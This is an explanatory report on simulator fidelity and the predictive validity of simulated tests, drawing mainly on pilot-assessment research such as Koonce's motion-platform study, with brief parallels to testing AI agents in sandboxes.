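# Physical and psychological fidelity in simulation-based performance assessment

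## What simulator fidelity means and what a simulated test must predict

Simulation-based performance assessment means judging how well someone does a task by watching them do an artificial version of it. Airlines examine pilots in mock cockpits, medical schools examine students on manikins and on actors who play patients, and AI developers run software agents inside closed copies of computer systems before giving them access to live ones. The artificial version is called a simulator, which can be anything from a cockpit on a motion platform to a written scenario. Fidelity is the degree to which the simulator resembles the real thing. Whether higher fidelity makes a better test depends on which features of reality the simulator copies and on how people want to use the result.

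Federal regulations require American pilots who are qualified to fly by instruments alone, in cloud that hides the ground, to log six instrument approaches and some holding and navigation tasks within every six months (eCFR, *Recent flight experience*). A pilot who lets this lapse for more than six months has to pass an instrument proficiency check, a set flight in which an instructor marks each manoeuvre against published standards. In principle, the pilot could fly it in an airplane, in a certified flight training device with a replica of the cockpit, or on a desktop computer with a yoke and pedals. Each of these produces a pass or a fail, and the regulator has to decide whether a pass on the desktop means the same as a pass in the airplane. Taylor, Talleur and colleagues (2005) tested this with 75 pilots in *The Effectiveness of a Personal Computer Aviation Training Device (PCATD)*.

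### Physical, functional and psychological fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely the simulator looks, sounds and feels like the real setting. Functional fidelity is how closely its responses to the user's actions match those of the real system. For example, when the pilot pushes the yoke forward, the nose should drop at the right rate and the airspeed should climb. Psychological fidelity is how far the simulator requires the same perceptions, decisions and skills as the real task and causes the same stresses. Some authors call the thinking part of this cognitive fidelity.

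Guidance from the FAA (2018), the US aviation regulator, for makers of small training devices covers all of these kinds of fidelity. In the better class of device, knobs and switches must have a realistic size and sit at the right distance from the pilot's seat. The instruments must respond to the controls with no perceptible lag, and lift must change with the angle of bank much as it does in the aircraft. The FAA also wants the pilot to be "mentally immersed", and asks for a more realistic cockpit to achieve this. The guidance therefore treats psychological fidelity as a result of physical fidelity. Sometimes it is, but a device can easily have one without the other.

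Suppose a flying school bolts the nose of a scrapped airplane to the classroom floor, with every switch in place but all the dials dead. This trainer has near-perfect physical fidelity but no other kind. The pilot can rehearse where to reach, but the switches do nothing, so there are no decisions to make. Now suppose the school uses a good flight model on a laptop, flown from the keyboard, and an instructor freezes the program after each step to talk through the next one. (The FAA would not approve this setup, since its guidance rules out flying by keyboard, mouse or gaming joystick.) The simulated airplane behaves correctly, but the setup looks nothing like a cockpit, and the pilot never has to divide attention between the dials, the radio and the clock, which is much of what makes instrument flying hard.

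A test can have psychological fidelity without physical fidelity. For example, a pilot could sit at a bare table with a chart and a stopwatch while a colleague reads from a script of clearances, worsening weather and falling fuel in real time. The pilot has to decide when to give up on the destination. Even without a cockpit, the decision and some of the pressure are close to the real ones. The exercise would be useless for testing how well the pilot holds an altitude.

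The same distinction applies to software. Suppose a company wants to test how well an AI agent, a language model that can take actions in other programs, handles refunds. It builds a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent cannot touch live systems. If the sandbox copies the company's real screens and email formats exactly but every button returns the same "success" message, it has only physical fidelity. Alternatively, the sandbox might contain a working clone of the order database, with all the real rules, and give the agent a bare command line and instructions such as "refund order 1182". This version has functional fidelity but little else, because whoever wrote the instruction has already made the decision that the agent would have to make at work. A plain text file that contains a long, contradictory exchange with an angry customer and asks what to do next requires the same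 judgement as the job, even though it has no screens or database.

When the performer is a model that takes in only text, the "look" of the setting has to mean the text itself, such as file names, dates and the layout of logs. Stress may have no counterpart in a machine, in which case psychological fidelity concerns only perceptions, decisions and skills.

### Other meanings of the same words

Other authors use these terms differently. Hays (1980), in *Simulator Fidelity*, a review for the US Army Research Institute, found that writers used several terms for the same idea and also used the same term for different ideas. Some used "psychological fidelity" to mean the trainee's impression that the simulator duplicated the real equipment, while others meant how fully the simulator exercised the mental skills of the job. These meanings are distinct because a trainee can find a simulator convincing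 even if it exercises the wrong skills. Hays proposed reserving "fidelity" for the equipment, with a physical and a functional part, and using ordinary terms such as perception and learning for what goes on in the trainee.

The remedy did not catch on. In a later review, Roberts and Stanton still call fidelity notorious for lacking a clear definition. Harris and colleagues, in *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* (2020), use "psychological" for perceptual and cognitive demands, treat emotion separately, and include the simulator's responses in physical fidelity. In medicine, StatPearls' *The How When Why of High Fidelity Simulation* uses "psychological" for the emotional response. *From Realism to Learner Engagement* (Pico, Evain and colleagues, 2026), also written for medical teachers, divides fidelity into physical, emotional and contextual. Contextual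 fidelity is whether events unfold as they would on a real ward. The bottom row gives the usage in this report.

| | Looks, sounds, feel | Response to actions | Demands on thinking | Emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hays | physical | functional | outside the term | outside the term |
| Harris and colleagues | physical | physical | psychological | affective |
| StatPearls | physical | functional | conceptual, in part | psychological |
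| Pico and colleagues | physical | physical | contextual, in part | emotional |
| Usage here | physical | functional | psychological | psychological |

*Interprofessional simulation as an enhancement of psychological fidelity*, a study of medical and nursing students, takes functional fidelity to mean responding as a real patient or real equipment would. This is the closest match to the bottom row on functional fidelity. Its authors say they tried for some time to avoid the word "fidelity" before going back to it.

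Some recent proposals go beyond vocabulary and define fidelity by a simulation's purpose. Pico and colleagues want "high fidelity" to mean that a simulation's design fits its teaching goals. *The use of Simulated Observations in Medical Simulation* mentions a similar definition, in which a simulation has high fidelity if its cues prompt the behaviour that the teacher wants. This is sensible advice for course designers, but as a definition it would make it impossible to test whether fidelity helps, because any simulator that failed at its purpose would by definition have low fidelity.

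Psychological fidelity is open to the same circularity if the only evidence for it is that the scores came out right, so it needs a separate measure. Harris and colleagues suggest comparing mental effort, brain activity or eye movements between the simulated and the real task. They describe a study in which expert surgeons' eyes fixed on more points, for a shorter time each, in the real operation than in the virtual one. This difference is evidence of a gap in psychological fidelity that doesn't depend on the surgeons' scores.

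### Training and assessment

Simulator practice used for training should improve later performance of the real task, an effect psychologists call transfer of training, whereas simulator scores used for assessment should predict that performance. Writers often conflate the two. StatPearls, for instance, recommends high-fidelity simulation for both teaching and assessment, though most of the studies it reviews are about learning or confidence.

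In *Effectiveness of personal computers to meet recency of experience requirements*, Taylor, Talleur and colleagues (2003) found that pilots who practised instrument skills in a desktop or certified device over six months kept their proficiency at least as well as pilots who practised in an airplane. Two years later, Taylor and colleagues pointed out that this left open whether a desktop device was fit for giving the instrument check. They also had reason to question the certified device. Of 59 pilots in the earlier research who had taken a check in one to regain their currency, only 22 went on to pass in an airplane. But only 45 of all 106 pilots passed the airplane check, and pilots who need to regain currency are presumably rustier, so the figure is only grounds for suspicion.

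US rules now distinguish between practice and the check in roughly this way. A pilot may log the six-monthly practice in any approved device, including small "aviation training devices", the category that replaced the old desktop approvals. The eCFR text lists only aircraft, full flight simulators and flight training devices for the check. But under FAA guidance, the approval letter for an advanced aviation training device can also cover the check, while a basic device gets credit only for practice.

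A device can train pilots well and still be useless for finding the weaker ones, as an invented example with four pilots shows. Before practicing in the device, they would score 50, 60, 70 and 80 in the airplane. After practice, they score 60, 70, 80 and 90. Their scores inside the device, in the same order, were 70, 90, 60 and 80. The correlation between these scores and their airplane scores is zero.

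A simulator can succeed as training by improving everyone's performance and still fail as an assessment. Assessment depends on differences between individuals, and the simulator's scores may reflect something irrelevant, such as familiarity with a mouse.

Some features that make a simulator good for training make it worse for testing. Hays relays a list of the advantages simulators have over real equipment for teaching, including immediate feedback, prompts, and difficulty that adjusts to the trainee. In a test, a prompt reminds the pilot who was about to forget a step, so the examiner misses the pilot they most want to identify. Adjusting the difficulty pushes everyone towards the same score. Conversely, a single hard simulated flight with no feedback or second attempt may rank pilots well but teach them almost nothing.

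Hays concluded that the central question for trainers was training effectiveness, and that fidelity was a means to it. The counterpart for tests is predictive validity, which Harris and colleagues say anyone must establish before using a simulator to select people.

### Predictive validity and reliability

The criterion is the real-world performance that the tester wants to predict. For an instrument pilot, it might be the quality of every flight in cloud over the next year. Nobody observes all of those flights, so researchers settle for a sample, such as one check flight in an airplane.

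Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast the criterion, and researchers usually give it as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, test scores plotted against criterion scores lie on a rising straight line, so each test score predicts the criterion score exactly. At 0, as with the four pilots, a straight-line forecast from the test is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the criterion that the test accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter.

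Reliability is how consistent a performer's scores are when the measurement is repeated. A pilot's score on a single check flight depends partly on the wind, the examiner and luck. The standard model splits each score into a true score, which is the pilot's average over endless repeats, and an error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores, and it can be estimated from the correlation between two repeats.

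Error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904, and the effect has the name attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(test reliability × criterion reliability)

If the errors in the test and criterion scores are random and unrelated to each other, they increase the spread of each set of scores but add nothing to the covariance, which is the extent to which the two sets move together. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two spreads, so these errors weaken it.

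Suppose the skill a simulator measures has a true correlation of 0.8 with real flying skill, the simulator score has a reliability of 0.7, and the single airplane check has a reliability of 0.5. The square root of 0.7 × 0.5 is about 0.59, so the expected correlation between the two scores is 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.47. That accounts for 22 percent of the variation and looks mediocre. With these reliabilities, even a simulator that measured exactly the right skill would have an expected correlation of only about 0.59.

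Measuring airplane performance more reliably can therefore raise the observed correlation more than improving the simulator does. If an expensive new simulator raises the true correlation from 0.8 to 0.9, the observed correlation rises from 0.47 to 0.53. If researchers instead keep the old simulator and average four airplane flights per pilot rather than using one, the reliability of the criterion rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation rises to 0.60. A low correlation can come from an unrealistic simulator or a noisy airplane check, and researchers can't tell which from the correlation alone. Having some pilots take the airplane check twice, as one group did in the 2005 experiment by Taylor and colleagues, helps by showing how well one airplane check predicts another.

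Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing 0.47 by 0.59 to recover the 0.8. The result depends on the reliability estimates. If they had estimated the reliability of the airplane check at 0.35 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation would have been about 0.95. The formula also assumes independent errors. An examiner who marks both flights and favors the same pilots each time will raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to the simulator. A regulator has to act on the actual simulator score, including its measurement error, so the appropriate figure for that purpose corrects only for unreliability in the airplane check, which gives about 0.67 here.

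### Relative and absolute validity

Simulator and airplane scores can correlate perfectly even when one set is consistently lower. If a simulator gives each of the four pilots 20 points fewer than the airplane does (40, 50, 60 and 70 instead of 60, 70, 80 and 90), the correlation is 1. But with a pass mark of 75, all four fail in the simulator and two pass in the airplane. This simulator has relative validity because it ranks the pilots correctly, but it lacks absolute validity because its scores don't match the real-world values. The same terms apply to differences between conditions. A simulator has relative but not absolute validity if it correctly shows that pilots do worse at night than by day but gets the size of the difference wrong.

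Whether a simulated test must predict candidates' level of performance or only their ranking depends on the decision. An airline with ten applicants and two vacancies needs only the ranking. An examiner with a fixed pass mark also needs the level, as does a company that wants to know how often its AI agent will issue a wrong refund once it handles real orders. A company that only has to choose between two agents can use a sandbox that overstates the performance of both, as long as the better agent still scores higher.

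Matching averages do not establish absolute validity. The training device scores of 70, 90, 60 and 80 average 75, as the airplane scores do, and two pilots pass in each. Comparing only averages or pass rates would suggest that the device and the airplane are interchangeable. But only one of the two pilots who pass in the device also passes in the airplane, and one of the two who fail in the device passes in the airplane.

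## Theories of which similarities matter

For a pilot's score in a training device to predict performance in the airplane, the two tasks must have something in common, and psychologists have argued since 1901 about what that is. Most of them were interested in training, so their theories explain when practice at one task improves performance of another. Applying these theories to tests takes an extra step, because a test has to measure differences between people.

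### Identical elements

The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth held that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two contain identical elements. They rejected the belief, held by many educators around 1900, that studying hard subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthened the mind for everything else.

In one of Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. They improved after a thousand or more guesses, but they improved less at judging other shapes, and some did not improve at those at all. Skill at judging one size did not reliably transfer even to the next size. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth checked six series of guesses, and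 in four of them such differences were too large and too common to be explained by chance. Where practice did help with other shapes, they attributed the improvement to particular habits, such as comparing a triangle with a remembered rectangle or correcting for a tendency to guess low.

They also saw a connection with testing. If practice at one task improves another, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other, so a correlation of zero is evidence against any transfer. But a positive correlation doesn't prove transfer, because two tasks can also correlate when both draw on the same inborn capacity. This second explanation complicates research on training, but it is not a problem for testers, who only need the test to correlate with the criterion, whatever the reason.

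The weak point of the theory is the word "element". The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review of training research, points out that it is circular to observe transfer and then infer which elements must have been identical. Naming the elements in advance is hard, but some researchers have done it. Singley and Anderson wrote out 107 rules that could simulate editing in three text editors, with some rules common to all three and some unique to one. They predicted that people would learn a second editor faster the more of its rules they already knew, and their data strongly supported this.

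Two other experiments in the same review show that how alike two tasks look can be a poor guide to how much practice on one helps with the other. MacKay asked people who spoke both English and German to say a sentence 12 times as fast as they could. They got steadily quicker, levelling off at about two seconds. When they then said the same sentence in the other language, they were just as quick, although the mouth movements were completely different. Logan and Klapp gave people sums such as "does A + 2 = D?", using ten letters of the alphabet. At first, each extra step through the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to the time people took to answer. After 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each, it added 45 milliseconds. When the experimenters switched to ten other letters, the time per step rose nearly to where it had started.

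A designer who relied on surface resemblance would have got both of these cases wrong. The bilingual speakers were already practised at pronouncing both languages, so they only had to learn the content of the sentence, which was the same in both versions. The people doing letter sums had stopped counting and were remembering answers, which didn't help them with new letters. What counts as an element therefore depends on how the performer does the task, and this can change with practice. If an airline examines pilots on the same simulated approach every year, the exam may come to test their memory of that approach rather than their flying.

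Recognising when to use a skill can be an element too. Charney and Reder proposed that learners never practise this if their training always makes the right procedure obvious. An examiner who announces an engine failure likewise removes the need to notice it. Recognising an answer and producing one can also be separate skills. People trained by Knerr and colleagues to recognise correct flight paths got better at recognising them but not at producing them. On this theory, a multiple-choice test about flight paths shares fewer elements with flying than its subject matter suggests.

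Some later theorists thought that partial similarity could do harm. *Specification of Training Simulator Fidelity* (Baum, Smith and colleagues, 1982), a research plan for the US Army, describes two versions of this idea. In the Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis of 1927, transfer falls as two tasks become less alike, turns negative at moderate similarity, and returns to zero when they have nothing in common. Osgood's 1949 model separates what the performer perceives from what the performer has to do, and predicts the most harm when a familiar cue calls for the opposite action. If the flap lever in a replica cockpit worked backwards, for example, experienced pilots would move it the wrong way, while beginners would have no habit to overcome. A test in this simulator might rank beginners above experts even though the cockpit looks almost perfect. It is uncertain how common such reversals are. When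 Bugelski and Cadwallader tested Osgood's model in 1956, the results supported its predictions about helpful transfer but not those about harmful transfer.

### Realism, cost and the skill of the performer

Device designers took a simpler lesson from this research, that a more realistic trainer is a better one. Doozandeh (2020), in *From Surface Realism to Training Considerations*, traces this belief partly to the theory of identical elements. This is a loose reading of the theory, because Thorndike and Woodworth would not have needed to count a detail that no pilot uses, such as the color of the cabin carpet, as an element of flying.

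The psychologist Robert Miller gave the engineers' view its best-known form in *Psychological Considerations In The Design Of Training Equipment* (1954), a US Air Force report written mainly for people who specify and design training devices. Miller defined "engineering fidelity" as how closely a trainer duplicates the physical, functional and environmental conditions of the real equipment. As fidelity rises, the value of the training follows an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off, while cost rises faster and faster. Beyond some level of fidelity, which Miller called the point of diminishing returns, further gains in training are no longer worth the cost.

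In mathematical terms, if *T* is the value of the training in dollars, *C* the cost and *f* the level of fidelity, the best level is where *T* − *C* is largest. Short of the two extremes, this happens where one more unit of fidelity adds as much value as it adds cost:

*T*′(*f*) = *C*′(*f*)

Because the curve is S-shaped, a buyer who improves a device in small steps and judges each upgrade by itself can stop too early. In an invented example, the first upgrade costs $10,000 and adds $1,000 of training value, and the next costs $20,000 and adds $60,000. The buyer would reject the first upgrade and miss the net gain of $31,000 from making both.

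The curve is a hypothesis, and Baum and colleagues wrote in 1982 that neither experiments nor field data had substantiated it. Writers often mention it alongside an experiment by Povenmire and Roscoe in which student pilots spent 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer. The first three hours saved about 5.2 hours of flying, the next four saved another 1.6, and the last four saved only 0.7. But every student used the same trainer, so the results show diminishing returns to training time, not to realism.

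A deeper problem is that Miller's horizontal axis treats fidelity as a single dimension. Baum and colleagues note that a simulator can duplicate the real equipment exactly in only one way but can depart from it along many dimensions. Two devices could sit at the same point on the axis, one with excellent scenery and sluggish controls and the other the reverse, and there is no reason to expect them to train equally well.

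Applying the curve to assessment would mean replacing training value with predictive validity, and the new curve might look nothing like the old one. *The Relationship Between Fidelity and Learning in Aviation Training and Assessment* (Noble, 2002) describes a study of airmen learning to refuel fighters in flight. All those who practised in a simulator qualified in it. In the air, 10 of 19 then qualified, compared with 2 of 10 who had only had a briefing. The simulator was evidently useful for training, but because everyone passed in it, a pass could not be used to predict which nine would fail in the air.

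Miller's report already had a chapter on how the degree of simulation should vary with the stage of learning. *Fidelity in the Design of Instructional Simulations* (Alessi, 1988) turned this into a separate curve for each level of skill. Realism helps novices up to a moderate level and then gets in their way, whereas experts continue to benefit from more of it. The explanation is that details such as radio chatter and turbulence use up attention that a beginner needs for basic control of the airplane, while an expert has attention to spare.

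Imperial College London's *The Wrong Question in Immersive Learning* reports that people who already know a subject learn about 0.43 standard deviations better from more complex instruction with less help. This agrees with Alessi's claim but doesn't quite test it, because help and realism are different.

Noble extends the argument to assessment, suggesting that very realistic simulators suit the testing of experts but that the best level for everyone else may fall short of full realism. The claim about novices is hard to accept without qualification. If a real cockpit overwhelms a student pilot, a test meant to predict how that student will fly a real airplane tomorrow should overwhelm the student too. A less realistic simulator makes sense when the examiner wants to know something else, such as whether the student has memorised the engine-fire procedure or how good the student is likely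 to be after another fifty hours of training.

The claim about experts rests on a better argument. Skilled performers use cues that beginners do not notice, such as a change in the sound of the engine. A simulator without engine noise removes a cue that only experts use, so the scores of experts and beginners move closer together. Gagné had already suggested in 1954 that designers save the highest fidelity for measuring expert performance.

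### Matching the mental work

Miller and Alessi both started from the equipment and asked how much of it to copy. The organisational psychologists Steve Kozlowski and Richard DeShon argued in 2004 that designers should start from the mental processes behind good performance and build a simulation that prompts them. On this view, physical realism is worth adding when those processes depend on it, and a desktop radar game can require the same monitoring, prioritising and teamwork as a warship's control room while looking nothing like it.

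This answers the question of which details to include more definitely than Miller does. Hays quotes a manufacturer's proposal that makes the rule usable by counting a simulated cue as good enough when a trainee can tell the same things apart with it as with the real one. For example, a pilot coming out of low cloud has to judge quickly whether the lights ahead belong to the runway. The simulated view must make that judgement as hard as it really is, but the grass beside the runway can be a flat green.

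The theory also makes falsifiable predictions about assessment. Better graphics should not change the ranking of pilots if they don't change the judgements. Removing a plain-looking cue that good pilots rely on should change the ranking, even if nobody complains that the simulator is less realistic. Experiments that vary one kind of realism at a time can test the corresponding predictions about training.

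Designing for psychological fidelity requires knowing which processes are relevant. Decades of task analysis help with a well-understood task such as flying an instrument approach, but the designer of a simulation for a new job may be guessing. Physical realism then has an advantage, because copying everything also copies the things that nobody knew were important.

Dissatisfied with the emphasis on equipment in medical education, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) recommended in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation based training* that teachers replace the term "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment". Functional task alignment is how well the workings of the simulator correspond to the setting where the learner will use the skill, and they wanted designers to give it priority. For a lesson on placing a needle, a foam block that resists the needle as tissue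 does would then rank above a lifelike plastic arm that does not. They also recommended increasing learners' engagement and willingness to suspend disbelief.

Lawrence Grierson, who also studies medical education, replied in the same year that the concept should be repaired rather than dropped. Grierson agreed that teachers had come to use "high fidelity" for simulators that look realistic, with little regard for whether the realistic features were relevant to the skill. But fidelity ordinarily means the faithfulness of one thing to another, and without some notion of this kind it is hard to explain why practice on a simulator should prepare anyone for a patient. Grierson proposed defining fidelity by information processing. A faithful simulator makes the learner take in information, choose a response and control a movement as the real task does.

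Much of this dispute is about terminology. Functional task alignment is a kind of fidelity, and both sides would spend the money on the foam block. The two positions differ more on assessment. Engagement and suspended disbelief matter a great deal to teachers, who need students to keep practising, but examiners need them only to the extent that they make candidates try as hard, and worry as much, as they would at work. Grierson's version is therefore easier to turn into an assessment standard, because one can compare how people process information in the simulator and in the real task, for instance by timing their responses.

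Neither proposal gives designers a procedure for deciding which similarities matter. Doozandeh argues that the loss of faith in fidelity has left simulator builders with little guidance, and suggests starting with video recordings of experts at work. This would at least identify candidate elements before anyone has seen the test scores, which avoids the circularity of the 1901 theory. However, much of what distinguishes experts may be what they notice, which recordings don't directly show.

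### Why exact copies fail

*On the nature and evaluation of fidelity in virtual environments* (Stoffregen, Bardy and colleagues, 2003) argues that building a perfect copy, which would make all these choices unnecessary, is essentially impossible. With rare exceptions, what reaches the senses in a simulator cannot be identical to what reaches them in the real system. The argument mainly concerns simulators that move the user.

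A motion platform would need the length of a runway to reproduce an airplane's take-off acceleration in full. An airplane accelerating at 2 metres per second squared covers 1 metre in the first second, 4 metres in two seconds and 25 metres in five. Simulator builders instead tilt the cabin backwards so that gravity presses the pilot into the seat. This feels much like acceleration, but the inner ear also senses the rotation as the cabin tilts.

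Stoffregen and colleagues argue that users can tell from such differences that they are in a simulator. Users who do rarely mistake the simulation for the real thing, and asking them how real it felt measures an illusion they may never have had. The researchers suggest that basing measures of fidelity on performance would be more useful in many cases.

This is a good reason to distrust questionnaires about realism, but a simulator may still be a good test even if people can tell it isn't real. Pilots know they are not in the air, yet they may scan the instruments just as they would in flight. The knowledge is more likely to affect behaviour that depends on consequences, such as taking a risk to save time. The proposal to measure performance becomes circular if the measure is the test score, so it needs a different measure, such as the pattern of control movements.

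Text may be one of the exceptions that a simulation can copy exactly, at least briefly. A company testing a customer-service agent can replay a real customer's first message character for character. Once the agent gives a reply that the real customer never received, the simulation has to generate the customer's answer, and the copy is no longer exact.

### Samples and signs

Psychologists who design employment tests considered resemblance with prediction in mind from the start. In 1968 Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished signs from samples. A sign is a score that indicates an underlying trait, as when an airline uses a puzzle about rotating shapes to measure spatial ability. A sample is a piece of the behaviour that the employer wants to predict, such as flying a landing approach in a simulator. Wernimont and Campbell urged employers to rely more on samples, because people tend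 to behave consistently in similar situations.

A sign requires two inferences, from the score to the trait and from the trait to the job, and either can be wrong. A sample doesn't require inferring a trait, but it assumes that candidates can already do something like the job. An applicant who has never flown cannot provide a useful sample of instrument flying, and spatial ability may be the best thing the airline can measure. Signs work through the shared capacities that Thorndike and Woodworth mentioned, which is why a cheap test that bears little resemblance to a job can still predict performance in it.

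James Asher and James Sciarrino took the idea further in 1974 with what they called point-to-point correspondence, which holds that the more features a test shares with the job, the better it should predict performance. This applies the theory of identical elements to testing, and it has the same problem of deciding which features to count. It also gives every shared feature equal weight, which cannot be right for a test. Adding a landing gear lever to a simulator gives it one more feature in common with the airplane, but lowering the gear does not help distinguish good pilots from bad ones, because they all do it correctly.

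An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that real performance is the sum of ten independent skills. Pilots differ only a little in nine of them, such as tuning radios and reading charts, each of which contributes 1 unit of variance. They differ greatly in the tenth, deciding when to abandon an approach, which contributes 16 units. The total is 25. If a test measures some of these skills without error and nothing else, its correlation with real performance is

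√(variance of the skills in the test ÷ total variance)

A test of the nine minor skills has nine of the ten points of correspondence and a correlation of √(9/25), or 0.6, while a test of the decision alone has only one point but a higher correlation of √(16/25), or 0.8.

Simulators also require skills that the job does not. If the decision test runs on a computer and skill with the mouse adds 9 units of unrelated variance, the test's correlation with job performance falls from 0.8 to 0.64, which is still higher than that of the test with nine points in common. A tester should therefore identify the parts of the job on which performers differ most, reproduce those, and avoid adding differences that do not exist on the job.

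### Realistic tasks or more tasks

Even an ideal sample of tasks is only one sample, and Michael Kane, Terence Crooks and Allan Cohen, specialists in educational measurement, explained in 1999 why this creates a trade-off between realism and reliability. Judging real-world ability from a performance test requires three inferences. Scoring goes from what the candidate did to a mark. Generalization goes from the mark on these particular tasks to the average the candidate would get over all tasks of the same kind. Extrapolation goes from that average to performance in the real world.

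Realistic tasks make extrapolation safer, but they are slow and expensive, so testers can use fewer of them, which weakens generalization. The loss can be large because performance varies a lot from one task to the next. In an extreme case, Thorndike and Woodworth's volunteers could be twice as accurate at judging one area as at judging a neighbouring one. If skills are anywhere near that specific, a pilot's approach to one airport in one kind of weather reveals little about the pilot's next approach, however realistic the simulation is.

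These invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. An examiner can afford either one full simulated flight or eight shorter, simpler exercises. A single task of either kind has a reliability of 0.2. If candidates could do endless tasks, so that luck averaged out, their scores would correlate with performance across the whole range of real flights at 0.95 for the full simulated flights and 0.70 for the simpler exercises.

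For the one realistic flight, the attenuation formula gives an expected correlation of

0.95 × √0.2 ≈ 0.42

For the eight exercises, the examiner first needs the reliability of their average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of *k* equivalent tasks from the reliability *r* of one:

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = (8 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67

The expected correlation is then

0.70 × √0.67 ≈ 0.57

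The eight simpler exercises together predict real performance better than one realistic flight, accounting for about 33 percent of the variation compared with 18 percent. They would keep this advantage if they were less realistic, as long as their correlation with real flying, with luck averaged out, stayed above about 0.52. This threshold is 0.42 divided by √0.67, which is about 0.82.

The result depends heavily on the price of realism, as the same invented figures show for other numbers of tasks:

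| Number of tasks | Reliability of the average | Correlation, realistic flights | Correlation, simple exercises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Two realistic flights still fall short of eight exercises, but three do better, and matching those three would take fifteen exercises. An examiner who can run realistic tasks cheaply should therefore prefer them. Software tests may often meet this condition, because a detailed sandbox can cost little to run a hundred times once it is built. Extra runs help with generalization only if they contain different tasks, because repeating one task gives a precise estimate of performance on that task alone.

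The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that the tasks are equivalent and their errors independent. If one examiner marks all eight exercises and dislikes a candidate, the eight marks share that error, and averaging does not remove it.

The figure of 0.70 is the main worry in practice, because breaking a job into simple exercises leaves out the work of combining them. Noble, drawing on a 1985 paper by Walter Schneider, stresses that pilots have to divide their attention among many tasks, and that learners who perfect one task in isolation can become fixated on it. A pilot might hold altitude, work the radio and read the chart flawlessly in separate exercises but perform badly when all three come at once. If pilots differ mainly in how well they combine tasks, the correlation for the simple exercises could drop well below 0.52, and the single realistic flight would be the better test.

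## Experiments that test the same people in a simulator and in the real task

The most direct way to check a simulated test is to have the same people take it and then do the real task soon afterwards, and correlate the two sets of scores. By the early 1970s airlines relied on simulators but had not published such a check. American Airlines reported that 98 percent of the pilots in its simulator-based program earned their rating without first practising in the airplane. This suggests that the training was effective, but there were too few failures to show whether low simulator scores predicted failure.

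Koonce (1974) tested 90 pilots at the University of Illinois in both a simulator and an aircraft for a doctoral thesis, *Effects of Ground-Based Aircraft Simulator Motion Conditions Upon Prediction of Pilot Proficiency*. A journal version followed in 1979.

### Simulator motion and the prediction of flight

All 90 pilots were rated for twin-engine airplanes and instrument flying, but their experience ranged from 240 to 12,596 hours, and some had not flown for several years. On each of two days they flew a mission of ten manoeuvres in a simulator. On a third day they flew the same mission in a Piper Aztec, a light twin-engine airplane of the kind that the simulator represented. Five of the manoeuvres, such as holding near a radio beacon, were instrument flying. Pilots normally fly the other five, such as steep turns and the landing, by looking outside.

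Koonce divided the pilots into three groups of 30, which differed only in how the simulator moved:

- With no motion, the cabin stayed still.
- With sustained motion, the cabin tilted when the simulated airplane banked and stayed tilted until the pilot levelled the wings.
- With washout motion, the cabin tilted at the start of a turn and then crept back to level, too slowly for the pilot to notice.

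Washout motion is the most realistic of these, because in a properly flown turn a pilot feels the bank begin but feels upright again after a few seconds.

Two observers rode on every flight and filled in a booklet of 129 items without seeing each other's marks. Some items recorded how far the pilot strayed from the right altitude or heading, and others recorded whether the pilot did something on time, such as lowering the landing gear. Koonce divided each error by the spread of all errors on that item, averaged the results within each manoeuvre and added the ten averages. Correlations between the two observers' totals for the same flight ranged from 0.771 to 0.971.

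These figures measure agreement about a single flight. The pilots' performance varied much more from one day to the next. Ten pilots from each group flew the airplane twice, and their scores on the two flights correlated at only 0.647.

| Correlation between | No motion | Sustained motion | Washout motion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First and second simulator flights | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Second simulator flight and airplane, whole mission | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
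| Second simulator flight and airplane, instrument manoeuvres | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Second simulator flight and airplane, visual manoeuvres | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The whole-mission correlations average about 0.58, so a simulator flight predicted an airplane flight nearly as well as another airplane flight did. If 0.647 is the reliability of one airplane flight, the attenuation formula raises the correlations to about 0.60 with no motion, 0.90 with sustained motion and 0.61 with washout.

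One of the two observers in the airplane had already watched the same pilot in the simulator, which might have inflated these results. Koonce rotated the observers, so the simulator scores from one observer could also be compared with the airplane scores from another who had not seen the simulator flight. Those correlations were 0.43, 0.74 and 0.44, close to the figures in the table.

Koonce concluded that sustained motion predicted best and that washout motion did no better than no motion, but the evidence for an advantage of sustained motion is weak. Koonce reports only one significant difference between these correlations, which is between sustained and washout motion on the instrument manoeuvres (p = 0.05). Three groups and three kinds of score allow nine such comparisons, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. For the whole mission, a gap as large as that between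 0.72 and 0.48 would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time with groups of this size.

Koonce also weighted the ten simulator manoeuvres to best predict the airplane score, which raised the correlations to 0.72 with no motion, 0.87 with sustained motion and 0.65 with washout. Weights chosen to predict the observers' overall rating of the airplane flight gave 0.76, 0.91 and 0.65. All these correlations are too high, because ten weights fitted to 30 pilots typically produce a correlation of nearly 0.6 even from random numbers. The usual adjustment for this lowers the correlations with the airplane score to about 0.52, 0.80 and 0.34. The washout figure is then below the 0.49 obtained by simply adding up the manoeuvre scores.

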